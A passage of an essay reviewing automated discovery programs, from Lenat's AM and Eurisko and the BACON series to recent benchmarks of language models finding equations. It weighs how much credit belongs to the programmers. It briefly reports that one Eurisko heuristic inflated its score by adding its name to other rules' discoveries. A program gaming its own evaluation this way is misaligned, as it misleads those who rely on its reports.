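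Lenat says the first working chip of this type used the metal-sharing idea. But he cites a 1980 paper by Gibbons and a colleague for that chip, and describes chip design as Eurisko's most recent task, so the program may only have rediscovered their idea.

Eurisko's mathematics results are the most relevant to AM's plateau. Lenat gave Eurisko AM's starting concepts and 50 heuristics that covered most of what AM's heuristics had done, and it repeated many of AM's discoveries. It then ran for about 500 hours, starting from about 200 concepts in set theory and number theory, and considered another 1,000 concepts. Eurisko rated 200 of the new concepts as interesting, and a person later agreed. These 200 included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot.

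Eurisko's hit rate was 20% for all concepts and just under 2% for heuristics and slots, the discoveries that could improve the program's method. One of the 11 heuristics came from Eurisko's experience that multiplication was quick and factoring was slow. The heuristic was to search for a fast way to compute an inverse operation if the program was going to use it even once. This is sensible but not specific to numbers.

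Lenat reported that Eurisko devised no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. He believed AM had lacked such heuristics, so in mathematics, AM's domain, Eurisko did not solve the problem he had built it to solve. He suggested that mathematicians might have left little to find in such a well-explored field, or that his traditional way of representing mathematics was too rigid.

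The first suggestion is not very convincing. A heuristic did not have to be new to mathematicians to be useful to Eurisko, and a field with centuries of know-how should have plenty to rediscover. Perhaps Lenat meant that the 50 heuristics he supplied already included the easy ones. If so, the rest may have needed deeper experience than the program could get from trying examples.

Lenat also tried several other fields:

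- In Lisp programming, Eurisko worked with descriptions of 200 common functions and made a few improvements to its own code. It also exposed a small bug that made one of the language's tests for equality too slow.
- In a simulation of biological evolution, animals improved very little when their mutations were random, and quickly when Eurisko's heuristics guided them. The heuristics learned which changes worked well together, such as thicker fur with a thicker layer of fat.
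- In the board game Go, it adapted general strategies that Lenat had written with chess and bridge in mind, but it never played very well.

### What makes a field suitable?

These mixed results led Lenat to ask what made some fields better than others for automated discovery. He arrived at the following criteria:

- People should have explored the field as little as possible, so that there are still new things to find near the surface.
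- The program must be able to carry out experiments, either directly or in a simulation.
- The search space should be too large for people to search exhaustively by hand, but not so large that even heuristics are hopeless.
- There should be many objects and operations, of many kinds, related to each other in various ways.
- There should be many good heuristics and no good algorithm that makes them unnecessary.
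- The program needs ways to generate candidates, to prune the implausible ones early, and to evaluate the rest.
- The representation must suit the field, so that simple changes to a concept often produce another meaningful concept.

Lenat thought a field that met these criteria to an extreme degree would also be a good place to look for new heuristics. If a field is so new that it has no human experts, almost any useful rule the program finds will be a discovery.

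The criteria fit Eurisko's record well. Eurisko did its best work on Traveller and three-dimensional chips, which met the criteria best. Elementary mathematics clearly failed the first criterion. But Lenat acknowledged that using the criteria to explain his results was circular, because he had derived the criteria from those results. He said only further research could test them, in new fields and more deeply in the existing ones.

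Even then, a test would have been hard to interpret. The criteria are so vague that any failure in a new field could be attributed to a wrong representation. Traveller and chip design also had several advantages at once, including good simulators and little previous exploration, so these cases can't show which advantages mattered.

### How the record ends

In his 1983 paper, Lenat was still looking forward to that July's tournament, for which the rules were about to change again. He never entered Eurisko because, he told Johnson, the organisers had threatened to discontinue the tournaments if he won a third time. Eurisko's most famous run of success therefore ended for reasons unrelated to its abilities.

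Lenat planned to concentrate on chip design next. Johnson's August 1984 article still called Traveller the program's most profitable success. Its other examples, a memory cell and improvements to Eurisko's own code, had also appeared in the 1983 papers. That suggests Eurisko produced no major new results after 1982, but a magazine-style profile could easily have left some out. Lenat stopped working on Eurisko in 1984 and turned to Cyc, his common-sense project.

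According to a wiki article edited by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, Eurisko's main limit was that people had to enter many new concepts and starting heuristics for every field, and this led Lenat to Cyc. The 146 hand-written concepts for Traveller show how much work that could be. This would limit how many fields Eurisko could work in, but it doesn't explain why Eurisko would stop making discoveries in a field after that material had been entered.

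This is much weaker evidence of a plateau than the task list and experiments from AM. Johnson adds that after about 200 discoveries, AM's hit rate fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. He also describes an experiment, missing from Lenat's thesis, in which Lenat gave AM new heuristics and its hit rate rose slightly.

Nothing comparable has been found for Eurisko. The 20% figure in mathematics is an average over 500 hours, so it would be the same whether the discoveries came steadily or nearly all in the first week. The Worth ratings would not show which happened either, since one rule earned almost the maximum by adding its own name to other rules' discoveries. Lenat intervened so often in the Traveller runs that his account of them does not show what the program would have done alone.

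Eurisko showed a few signs of local plateaus, most clearly its shrinking agenda in the fleet game. But a game with fixed rules may have only so many good designs, and Eurisko found new designs when the organisers changed the rules. Lenat also mentioned that many of the program's "new" concepts were equivalent to old ones, but he didn't say whether this became more common over time. He thought Eurisko would eventually get bogged down unless it kept adding new kinds of slot.

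More evidence could still emerge. Stanford's archives hold a three-page review of the project, *Revuew of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project* (Hayes-Roth, 1983). Lenat later said he had kept no copy of the program, according to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, but the recovered version runs again. Someone could now run Eurisko for several hundred hours and count its useful discoveries. The result would still be open to argument, because nobody would weed out the bad rules each morning as Lenat did.

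## What did BACON and later science programs discover?

BACON looked for equations that fit tables of measurements. This was a narrower job than that of AM and Eurisko, which had to decide which ideas were worth pursuing. BACON's output is easier to judge because anyone can check a proposed law against the measurements.

BACON rediscovered more than a dozen well-known laws of physics and chemistry, such as Ohm's law of electric circuits and Snell's law of refraction. Its builders, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow, described the program in a series of papers and in a 1987 book, *Scientific Discovery*. The main dispute about BACON is over how much was left to discover once they had chosen the measurements.

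### Three rules and Kepler's third law

BACON's most basic operation was to relate two quantities. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give the three rules it used:

- If two terms rise together, define their ratio and examine its values.
- If one term rises as the other falls, define their product and examine its values.
- If a term has nearly the same value every time, propose as a law that it always has that value.

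BACON treated the terms it defined exactly like the ones it started with, so it could apply its rules again to the ratios and products it had defined.

Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, *D*, to the time it takes to orbit it, *P*. The table below shows BACON's rules applied to modern figures for the four inner planets, taken from Wolfram's *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (2019). Periods are in years, and distances are multiples of the Earth's.

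| Planet | *P* | *D* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.241 | 0.387 | 1.607 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Venus | 0.615 | 0.723 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.881 | 1.524 | 0.810 | 1.234 | 1.000 |

Distance *D* and period *P* rise together, so the first rule defines the ratio *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the second rule multiplies the two to get *D*²/*P*. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the second rule applies again and gives their product, *D*³/*P*². This product is the same for all four planets, so it becomes a proposed law under the third rule.

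The rules also allow steps that don't produce a constant. For example, *D*²/*P* rises with *P*, but their ratio, *D*²/*P*², is not constant. BACON therefore had to search, although with only two starting quantities, few wrong steps were possible.

With real data, a program also needs a standard for what counts as "nearly the same value". In the University of Auckland lecture slides *Discovering Qualitative and Quantitative Laws*, BACON takes the same three steps with figures for four moons of Jupiter. *D*³/*P*² ranges from 51.06 to 58.15, or from about 6% below the average to 7% above it. A program that allowed less variation would have missed the law, while one that allowed much more would have started to accept accidental patterns.

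### From two variables to many

*BACON*, a short 1977 paper by Langley, described a first version of the program, which studied objects in an artificial two-dimensional universe. The programmer wrote the laws of this universe and chose the attributes the program could observe. The program could not handle noise (random measurement errors) or find laws that hold only under certain conditions.

Later versions dealt with real laws that involve several quantities. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* describes the central idea of representing information at several levels, with observations at the bottom and the most general hypotheses at the top. A constant from one level could then serve as a measurement at the next.

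*The Search for Regularity* (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, 1984) illustrates this with the ideal gas law. BACON.6 received three values each for the quantity of gas *N*, its temperature *T* in degrees Celsius, and its pressure *P*, and could look up the volume *V* for each of the 27 combinations.

It first held the quantity at 1 and the temperature at 10 degrees, varied the pressure, and found that volume was inversely proportional to pressure. In other words, *PV* was constant, at about 2,355. At 20 and 30 degrees the constant was about 2,438 and 2,521. BACON treated these constants as new data and found that they rose in a straight line with temperature:

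*PV* = 8.32*T* + 2271.4

When it repeated the whole procedure with two and three units of gas, both numbers doubled and tripled. The general law is therefore

*PV* = 8.32*N*(*T* + 273).

Adding 273 to a Celsius temperature converts it to the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero. Nobody had given BACON that scale. The 27 measurements required 13 separate searches for a law, one for each group of results the program had to summarize.

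BACON.4 could also handle things that have names but no numerical value. For example, when someone mixes two liquids, the final temperature depends on their masses, their starting temperatures and what the liquids are. BACON couldn't put a name like "mercury" in an equation, so it invented a number for each substance.

BACON assigned each second substance a number by keeping water as the first substance, varying the second, and using one of the resulting slopes. At this stage the number was only a new label for a measurement. BACON then made mercury the first substance and repeated the experiments. The new slopes were linearly related to the stored numbers, so the numbers could now be used for prediction. The procedure had not guaranteed this. Physicists call this property specific heat. If water has a value of 1, ethyl alcohol has 0.456 and mercury 0.0332.

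BACON used the same method in chemistry. One unit of nitrogen combines with 0.57, 1.14 or 2.28 units of oxygen by weight, depending on the compound. BACON looked for a common divisor and found that these amounts are 1, 2 and 4 times 0.57. This pattern is an example of John Dalton's law of multiple proportions, which was important evidence for atoms.

Each version removed some limitation. *BACON.5* (Langley et al., 1981) added a simple kind of analogy for laws that treat two objects symmetrically, such as the conservation of momentum. BACON.6 handled noisy measurements better than the earlier versions, but it was less free to build an unexpected formula. The user had to list the forms a law might take, such as *y* = *ax*² + *bx* + *c*, and the program adjusted the constants to fit the data as closely as possible.

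### Where BACON stopped

BACON could fail to find a law it was capable of finding if it varied the quantities in the wrong order. In Langley and Zytkow's example, one unit of water at 20 degrees mixes with *M* units at 40 degrees, and the final temperature is 20(1 + 2*M*)/(1 + *M*). None of BACON's rules could find that formula, so BACON would get stuck if it varied the mass first. In the published runs, it always varied the temperatures first.

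BACON also had no good way to work out where a law stops applying. The law for mixing liquids fails if one of them freezes or boils, but BACON did not search for such limits. It ran every combination of the values it had been given and did not choose new experiments in response to the results.

Zytkow's FAHRENHEIT, which included a version of BACON, addressed all three problems. If it could find no law for one quantity, it moved that quantity to the end of the queue and tried the next. To find the limits of a law, it took larger and larger steps until the law failed, then repeatedly halved the interval to locate the boundary. It could also find laws that described the boundaries.

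FAHRENHEIT did not try every possible order. Its simple strategy needs at most *N*(*N* + 1)/2 attempts for *N* quantities, while a variant that reconsiders every choice could need *N*!, the number of ways to arrange *N* items. For six quantities, the maximum is 21 attempts with the simple strategy and 720 with the variant.

IDS, by Bernd Nordhausen and Langley, also described how an experiment unfolds. When a hot object touches a cold one, their temperatures first converge and then stay equal. IDS represented these as separate stages and looked for equations that connected them. It could also record the temperature at which one stage changes to another, and so form concepts such as melting point. As of 1988, its builders had tested it only on laws about heat.

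### The objection about Kepler's data

The philosopher David Chalmers and the cognitive scientists Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter thought BACON skipped the most important part of discovery, which is turning a confusing situation into a usable description. In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* (1992), they argued that much of AI research ignored how people do this because programmers wrote the descriptions by hand, and BACON was one of their main examples.

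Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, while BACON received two neat columns of numbers that were known to contain a law. According to an extract in course notes from SUNY Oswego, critics found it hard to avoid concluding that BACON's creators were "inadvertently guilty" of hindsight.

BACON's authors had already conceded some of this eight years earlier. Langley and colleagues noted that the programmer supplied the relevant variables and that BACON did nothing with its laws except print them. Their solution was to model other parts of science with other programs, some of which might eventually produce BACON's inputs. They had already built three:

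- GLAUBER sorted substances into classes such as acids, alkalis and salts, using facts about how they taste and react.
- STAHL worked out what substances are made of, and reproduced some of the reasoning behind the mistaken theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston.
- DALTON proposed how many atoms of each kind are in a molecule.

These programs handled an earlier step of discovery, but people still had to choose the facts they started from. GLAUBER's demonstration used 12 deliberately simplified facts about tastes and reactions.

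Langley and Zytkow also defended the more modest claim that BACON was a "sufficient" model, meaning it could find the same laws as historical scientists without necessarily following the same steps. They acknowledged that on close inspection the steps were different.

Chalmers and colleagues rejected in principle the idea that a separate module could supply ready-made descriptions, because they thought perception was too intertwined with the rest of thinking. This claim about how minds work goes further than the objection to BACON requires.

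The objection matters mainly because Kepler had to come up with the right columns before he could compare them. He could tabulate the planets' distances from the Sun because he had accepted Copernicus's view that they orbit it. None of BACON's rules could have produced that column from a record of where the planets appeared in the night sky. If BACON had only avoided the work of picking two columns from a larger table, the objection would be fairly weak, since even 20 columns make only 190 pairs, which a computer could try one by one.

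So BACON is a poor account of what Kepler did, but it shows that a simple search can find the equation once someone has identified the right quantities. This is a significant result because people had often regarded finding the equation as the creative step.

### Rules, conjectures and experiments

Other programs did produce new knowledge. Meta-DENDRAL, which a group at Stanford built in the 1970s, learned rules for interpreting mass spectra. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and measures their masses, which chemists use to work out the molecule's structure. An earlier program, DENDRAL, interpreted spectra using rules from human experts. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Meta-DENDRAL as one of the first important machine-learning systems because it inferred its rules from examples.

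Some of Meta-DENDRAL's rules, for a family of steroids, were new to chemists. But it could learn only one type of rule, about where molecules break and which atoms move, and chemists had supplied the terms for describing these events.

Graffiti, a later program that Siemion Fajtlowicz began at the University of Houston in the 1980s, made mathematical conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points connected by lines. It compared numerical properties of stored graphs and proposed inequalities between them, discarding any that a stored graph contradicted. Several mathematicians published proofs of its conjectures. Graffiti could use only the properties Fajtlowicz had programmed, and people had to supply the proofs.

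Simon Colton's HR, named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan, was closer to AM. It built new concepts from old ones with a small set of general operations, made conjectures about them, and used other programs to look for proofs or counterexamples. One of its concepts was numbers that are divisible by their number of divisors, such as 12, which has six divisors. Colton later learned that other mathematicians had already defined these numbers. HR's operations could be combined in so many ways that Colton had to limit how complicated a concept could become, which kept HR's results fairly close to the starting concepts.

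In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University published a program that, like BACON, searched for equations in data. It became known as Eureqa. It kept a population of equations, made random changes to them, combined parts of the better ones, and repeated the process. Given motion-tracking data from swinging pendulums, it found expressions for quantities that stay constant, such as energy.

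Eureqa also had a better test than BACON's third rule. Many expressions are constant for reasons unrelated to physics, such as sin²*x* + cos²*x*, which always equals 1, so Eureqa required a candidate formula to predict how the measured quantities change relative to each other. But people still chose what to measure and which mathematical operations to allow, and they had to recognise that a given formula represented energy. *DiscoverPhysics (2026)*, a benchmark for language models, makes the same point about equation discovery in general.

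The robot scientist Adam, also from 2009, went furthest in gathering its own data. It automated a whole cycle of research on yeast. Starting from a logical description of what biologists knew, it proposed which genes might produce certain enzymes, chose experiments that could separate the competing hypotheses, and ran them with laboratory robots. It then used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis. King, who led the project, considers Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. He traces the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to Zytkow and colleagues in 1990.

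Adam experimented on real yeast, which can behave in ways nobody expected, so it avoided the limit Lenat had seen in simulators. But it could test only certain kinds of hypotheses, such as whether a particular gene produced a particular enzyme, and couldn't determine that another kind of explanation was needed.

### Equation discovery with language models

A language model is trained on much more science than any of these programs contained, which helps it propose plausible equations. But this also makes its successes harder to interpret, because a model that produces Kepler's third law from a table of planets may be repeating it from its training data.

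*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found signs that language models were recalling equations from a standard set of 100 taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. The models' errors dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, whereas a real search would usually improve more gradually.

The researchers therefore built 239 problems that were harder to answer from memory. In 111 of them, called LSR-Transform, they rearranged a Feynman equation to solve for a different quantity. The other 128, called LSR-Synth, combined familiar terms with invented ones. For example, an equation for the speed of a chemical reaction might include the unusual term *kA*²/(1 + *βA*⁴), where *A* is a concentration.

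The best system recovered the correct form of the equation in 31.5% of the LSR-Transform problems. In LSR-Synth, the best result in any of the four scientific fields was 28.1%. The models were small even for 2025, so these scores don't indicate what current models can do.

Success rates on the benchmark also depend on how researchers define success, because a formula can fit the data very well without being the law that generated them. One system, LaSR, predicted every test point to within 10% on half of the LSR-Transform problems, but its equations had the right form on only 6% of them.

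Later systems score much higher on numerical fit. *InsightSR (2026)* reports 80% on LSR-Transform, compared with LaSR's 50% by the same standard. The 80% is not comparable with the 31.5% for recovering the equation itself. *A-SR (2026)*, which describes another system, cautions that the benchmark reduces but does not eliminate the risk of memorization, because a rearranged equation can still contain recognisable parts.

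In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured memorization directly. They collected 118 problems from current research and asked 14 models to write the published formula given only the input and output variables. All the models could write the formula for 11 problems, and none could for 46.

The researchers then altered each published law and built a simulator that followed the new version. In one problem, they added a term for how earthquake shaking weakens with distance. The models started without data and had to choose which experiments to run.

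GPT-6 recovered the complete altered law in 42% of the problems, and in 39% of those whose published formula no model had recalled, so its success depended very little on recall. The average across all models was 12% or 13%, whether or not they had recalled the original formula. In one problem, all 14 models found the published part of the law but missed the addition.

The models used at most a medium reasoning setting and had 30 turns per problem, so GPT-6 could probably score higher than 42%. That score is already good evidence that a language model can find an unfamiliar law from experiments it chooses itself, which BACON could not do.

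The objection about Kepler's data applies here too, though with less force. Huang and colleagues told the models which variables mattered and what the scientific problem was. *DiscoverPhysics* similarly criticizes earlier physics benchmarks, in which the structure of the problem is "largely given". These tests therefore don't show how well a model would do if it first had to work out what to measure.

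### Plateau or bounded task?

BACON did not plateau as AM did, because it had a fixed set of quantities to relate and was finished once it had related them. Its rules could take its own new terms as inputs, so it satisfied Haase's closure condition within a problem. But it did not use the gas law to help it find the next law. Eureqa and Adam also worked on problems that people had set up. Running any of these programs for longer would have provided little evidence about whether automated discovery plateaus.

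Graffiti and HR are closer to AM because they could keep proposing conjectures. But the number of published results still depended partly on whether mathematicians found the conjectures interesting enough to work on.

*Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more informative case, a system that carries improvements from one problem to the next. GPT-5.5 attempted a series of problems using a library of tools for analysing data and fitting equations, and a second copy of the model examined each failure. If the library lacked a necessary tool, the second copy wrote one. If the first copy had misused a suitable tool, the second copy revised the instructions or the rule for choosing the final equation. The system kept a change only if it could still solve every problem it had solved before.

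The researchers then froze the library and trained a much smaller model to use it. They also tested the tools without any model, running each one once in a fixed order. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, as judged by numerical fit. Each column uses a different standard of accuracy.

| System | LSR-Synth | LSR-Transform | Feynman equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools, no model | 43.4 | 6.3 | 33.3 |
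| Improved tools, no model | 77.5 | 77.5 | 62.1 |
| Improved tools, untrained small model | 66.7 | 63.1 | 59.6 |
| Improved tools, trained small model | 79.1 | 77.5 | 63.8 |

Almost all the improvement came from the new tools. The small model solved none of the LSR-Synth problems without them, and after training it used them to do only slightly better than the fixed procedure that used no model.

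The first two columns overstate the progress, because GPT-5.5 developed the tools on those same problems. The Feynman equations are a fairer test, since the researchers withheld them during development, and the score there still nearly doubled. These are textbook equations, however, and GPT-5.5 may have written the tools with prior knowledge of the kinds of formula physicists tend to use. An equally large gain on unfamiliar laws would be more convincing.

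This is an improvement in method of the kind Lenat wanted from Eurisko, and it came in steps. Li and colleagues tested ten successive versions of the library. Performance stayed flat when a new version added no operation that helped with the test problems, and rose sharply when the library gained the ability to test new families of equations.

BACON developed in a similar way, except that people diagnosed its failures. Langley and his colleagues would find a kind of law that the program couldn't handle, work out what was missing, and write the next version. GPT-5.5 did this job for ten rounds, with a test that immediately showed whether an equation fitted. The process ended when the development problems ran out, so it is unclear how much further it could have gone.

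## How much of the discovery was the programmer's?

BACON's builders acknowledged that they chose its measurements. Lenat's contribution to AM and Eurisko is harder to determine, because both programs seemed to explore without guidance and he was usually the only person watching them run. If Lenat did most of the discovering, the programs discovered less than first appeared, and there is less of a plateau to explain.

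### Ritchie and Hanna's critique

In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate their complaint that AI researchers were building large, impressive programs without clearly stating the ideas behind them, which left others with nothing solid to build on. When Ritchie and Hanna tried to work out from Lenat's thesis how AM had made its discoveries, they ran into several problems.

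Some of the published heuristics were vague. One applied when two expressions were "structurally similar", with no definition of similarity. Other rules were missing from the places where AM was supposed to look for them. AM's control procedure did not quite match Lenat's description of it as a simple loop that took the top task and ran the relevant rules. Some rules had conditions that began "After trying to", which implied that AM also kept track of what it had already attempted. Lenat had also mentioned "hacks" in the code without explaining them.

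Any of these gaps could have hidden part of the discovery process. AM might really have produced primes and Goldbach's conjecture, but by a different route from the one the thesis describes, such as through code that Lenat wrote with those results in mind.

Lenat had seen a version of the critique by October 1982, when he drafted a reply. He agreed with its general point, admitted that looking back over his code sent shivers down his spine, and wished that Ritchie and Hanna had chosen someone else's program. He also filled in many of the gaps:

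- AM kept its rules for suggesting new tasks in one big list. It ran all of them whenever the priority of the top task fell below a certain level, and that level changed slowly over time.
- For each task, AM ran the relevant rules in order and then ran them a second time. It kept a detailed record of its work on the task, so a rule could check whether any other rule had succeeded.
- The 243 rules in the thesis were really about 150 pieces of code. Three rules that worked together might be a single block, and some of the blocks were very big.
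- The "hacks" contained knowledge about writing code in Interlisp, the version of Lisp that AM used, and nothing specific to mathematics.

Lenat insisted that he had described the control procedure correctly and that only the rules were more complicated than they looked. His claim is not entirely convincing, because a second pass through the rules and a moving threshold both affect what the program does next.

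The figure of 150 is less damaging than it may sound, because a thesis can reasonably list three rules separately even if one block of code does all three jobs. But the shared code meant that nobody could easily switch off a single rule to see what it contributed, which would have been the obvious way to test whether the heuristics were responsible for a discovery.

Lenat conceded more in his answer about the hacks. He had started AM as a thesis on automatic programming (getting computers to write programs). He now described the writing and testing of tiny Lisp programs as a fundamental source of AM's power, and agreed that the passages Ritchie and Hanna found obscure were at the heart of how AM worked. If he was right about what the hacks contained, he had not hidden any mathematics in them. But in the thesis he had credited AM's success mainly to its heuristics, and readers without the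 code could not check what the rest of the program did.

Lenat and Brown replied in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which appeared directly after the critique in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence*. They attributed much of AM's success to the close match between Lisp and elementary mathematics, and asked where the meaning of AM's concepts "really resides". They also suggested that the program's ad hoc character, which critics disliked, might be a source of power. By then the dispute was largely about how to interpret AM, and new experiments would have been more useful than further argument.

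### What people gave AM

The step from sets to numbers is the clearest case of shared work. After AM had loosened Lenat's definition of equality into Same-size, an operation called Canonize looked for a standard form for lists. Given a loose test *p*₁ and a strict test *p*₂, it tried to find a function *f* such that

*p*₁(*x*, *y*) is true exactly when *p*₂(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) is true.

Here *p*₁ is Same-size, *p*₂ is equality, and *f* replaces every item in a list with the symbol T. Two lists have the same size exactly when this replacement makes them equal.

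Haase found that AM had used Canonize only once, for this step. The operation could recognise only a few ways in which one test might be looser than another, such as ignoring the order of the items, and these were fixed from the start. Its output was just a collection of T's. Lenat himself connected (T T T) with what all groups of three things have in common when he named the concept "Numbers".

The name probably had little direct effect, since AM could derive addition from bags of T's whatever the user called them. Naming the concept may have had an indirect effect, because one of AM's rules raised the priority of tasks involving anything the user had recently mentioned. Canonize is a bigger concern. It looks like a general operation but worked only once, on the case that leads to arithmetic, so it is hard to rule out that the programmer wrote it with arithmetic in mind.

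Lenat himself wrote in 1983 that little significance could be attached to AM's discovery of arithmetic, because AM started with the concept of a bag, and bags are the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic operations. He advised researchers to avoid well-developed fields, even if they only wanted to study how discovery works, because people have already found a good representation for such a field and the programmer is likely to start with it. The ready-made columns of data given to BACON drew a similar objection.

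Lenat contributed less to AM's later results. His faster procedure for finding divisors only saved time. He reported that the runs were otherwise unguided, and when he did steer AM toward known results, it reached them only two or three times faster.

AM's discovery of numbers with unusually many divisors is the best evidence that it was not simply carrying out Lenat's plan, since he had considered them a distraction. However, Lenat worked out most of the theory of these numbers himself, and he chose which of AM's runs to publish.

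### The 60/40 split

Lenat was much more involved in Eurisko's fleet designs. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for winning and Eurisko 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

Lenat did not explain how he arrived at these percentages, but he described who did what. Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and design rules, and recognised the significance of most of them. Lenat recognised the significance of the rest, and noticed errors in the rules that Eurisko would have taken a very long time to correct by itself. Eurisko was therefore the generator in the discovery loop, and both Eurisko and Lenat acted as evaluators.

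Lenat reviewed the results often enough that he could have strongly influenced the search without designing any ships himself. He went through them after every 12 hours or so of machine time, so the 1,300 hours he reported would allow for about 108 reviews. Each time, he could remove a bad rule before it influenced the next night's designs, or reward a good one.

On the other hand, the winning design was very different from the fleet Lenat supplied. He had never seen anyone play the game, so he probably did not have the final design in mind when he started.

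To help separate his contribution from Eurisko's, Lenat could have let Eurisko run without his morning reviews, and he could have reviewed fleets produced by purely random changes, without Eurisko's learned rules. He reported neither comparison. His 60/40 estimate is useful as an admission that his own part was large, but not as a measurement of it.

Eurisko also had a good deal of human help in mathematics. Lenat tidied up most of the number-theory concepts it discovered and again replaced a slow factoring procedure with a fast one.

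People had also prepared the 50 general heuristics that Eurisko started with. Lenat, Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon began condensing AM's 243 rules into this smaller set in 1978. Lenat wanted Eurisko itself to do this kind of work, finding a few general rules behind many specific ones.

### Why nobody repeated the results

Ritchie returned to the subject in *Learning from am* (1991), seven years after the original critique. He observed that very little work apart from Lenat's own had built on AM, and that other researchers had found its behaviour difficult to replicate or extend.

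Access to the code was one obstacle. Lenat was willing to share AM, and his thesis told readers where to find it on a Stanford computer, adding, "So if you want to steal AM, take all four files!" But readers needed access to that computer, and AM ran only in Interlisp, which took up more than half of the machine's main memory before AM was loaded. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, Lenat kept Eurisko's code to himself, and the papers about both programs avoided technical details.

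The lack of controlled experiments was another problem. Dietterich wrote in 1987 that AM had shown interesting and novel behaviour but was a "methodological failure", because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to establish what caused its successes and failures. He did not think AM was unusual in this respect.

In the same year, Haase praised Lenat for following up on AM's failures at all, since AI researchers usually dropped a project after a brief moment of attention. But Lenat's follow-up was a new program that changed the representation, the heuristics and the fields of study all at once, while Dietterich wanted experiments that could show which of these mattered.

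Haase came closest to replicating the programs. He wrote the first version of his discovery system, Cyrano, almost directly from Lenat's descriptions of AM and Eurisko, and Cyrano also progressed from set operations to numbers. Lenat's published accounts were therefore good enough to rebuild part of his work, which counts against the most suspicious reading of Ritchie and Hanna's critique. But Haase then changed the design, and in 1987 he said that Cyrano had not yet advanced far enough to show how such a program should narrow its search. He therefore could not use it to determine whether AM's later discoveries, or its plateau, would happen again.

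Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, also recovered many of AM's concepts. According to Dietterich, Shen developed a set of operations for making new concepts and applied them by brute force, which produced addition, multiplication, square roots, exponentiation and logarithms, among other things. This suggests that much of the work may have been choosing the right operations, which Lenat had done for AM. But Dietterich's list does not include primes or unique factorization, so it is less clear whether Shen's method would have reached AM's best-known results.

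Lenat was the person best placed to run the missing experiments, but by 1984 he had moved on to Cyc.

### The recovered source code

The code resurfaced in November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death. Two programmers were discussing his invitation to steal AM. The name "AM" is almost impossible to search for, so one of them searched for the file names in the thesis instead. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, this led to SAILDART, Bruce Baumgart's archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, where Lenat's old files included AM, Eurisko and his Traveller material.

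No successful run of the recovered AM seems to have been published. The files may come from different versions of the program. White-flame explains in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977* that one of the main files is much newer than the others, and that AM might need an older copy of that file to work.

Eurisko has fared better, because seveno4 got it running with almost no changes in Medley Interlisp, a revived programming environment. The *2024 Medley Interlisp Annual Report* (2024) lists it among the Medley community's projects. Anyone can follow seveno4's short instructions to compile the program, start it, and choose how much detail it prints.

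The program works, but there appears to be no published run that recreates the tournament fleets, the chip designs or the new heuristics, or that tracks how many useful discoveries Eurisko makes over time.

Even if a run produced a winning fleet, the fleet might not be a new discovery. Eurisko stored what it learned in the same kind of record as the concepts Lenat typed in, so the recovered files could already contain rules from 1981 or 1982. Anyone trying to repeat the experiment would have to find and remove those rules first.

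The same records might also help settle who deserves credit. Eurisko's records had slots for their creator, either a person or a heuristic, and their time of creation. For example, the record Lenat published for the energy gun lists him as its creator and gives the time as 16:19 on June 4, 1981, a month before the first tournament.

If the recovered records still have these labels, someone could count how many of the useful rules came from Eurisko and how many from Lenat. The count would be better evidence than his 60/40 estimate, but it would miss the rules he deleted and might not show which ones he rewrote. Eurisko's own records were also sometimes wrong, as when a heuristic added its name to other rules' discoveries.

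### What a shared plateau can show

Lenat's contribution does not fully explain why AM stopped. He made most of it at the start, by supplying concepts, operations and rules that suited sets and simple arithmetic. AM still had all of these at the end of a run, but they were less useful by then. This explanation therefore overlaps with those about heuristics and representation. AM may have depended heavily on what Lenat had built into it, but that leaves open which part stopped being enough.

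Eurisko is harder to interpret because Lenat kept helping it during its runs. He listed close work with a human expert as one of the most powerful remedies for a program like AM whose hit rate had fallen, though he thought it would help less in new fields that had no experts yet. He gave Eurisko much the same kind of help every morning during the fleet game.

The two tournament wins therefore do not show that Eurisko could have kept making discoveries by itself. The lack of major new results after 1982 may reflect a limit of the program, or Lenat may have had less time for it or fewer ideas about how to help it. Because it is hard to tell these causes apart, Eurisko's record is weak evidence for any explanation of the plateau that concerns only the program.

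## Did the programs outgrow their representations?

In his thesis, Lenat blamed AM's plateau on its inability to write new heuristics. By 1983 he thought the language AM used for its concepts was even more important. AM wrote its definitions in Lisp, which happens to express elementary mathematics very concisely. A small change to a short definition often produced another meaningful concept, but this worked less well as the definitions grew longer.

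### Small edits to short programs

Each of AM's concepts had a definition, a Lisp program that tested whether an object was an example of the concept. Lenat illustrates this with SetOfSets, the concept of a set whose members are all sets:

```
(λ (s) (AND (Apply* (Defn Set) s)
            (EVERY s (Defn Set))))
```

The program takes an object *s* and checks that *s* is a set and that every member of *s* is a set. To generalize the concept, AM could replace the word Set with List:

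```
(λ (s) (AND (Apply* (Defn List) s)
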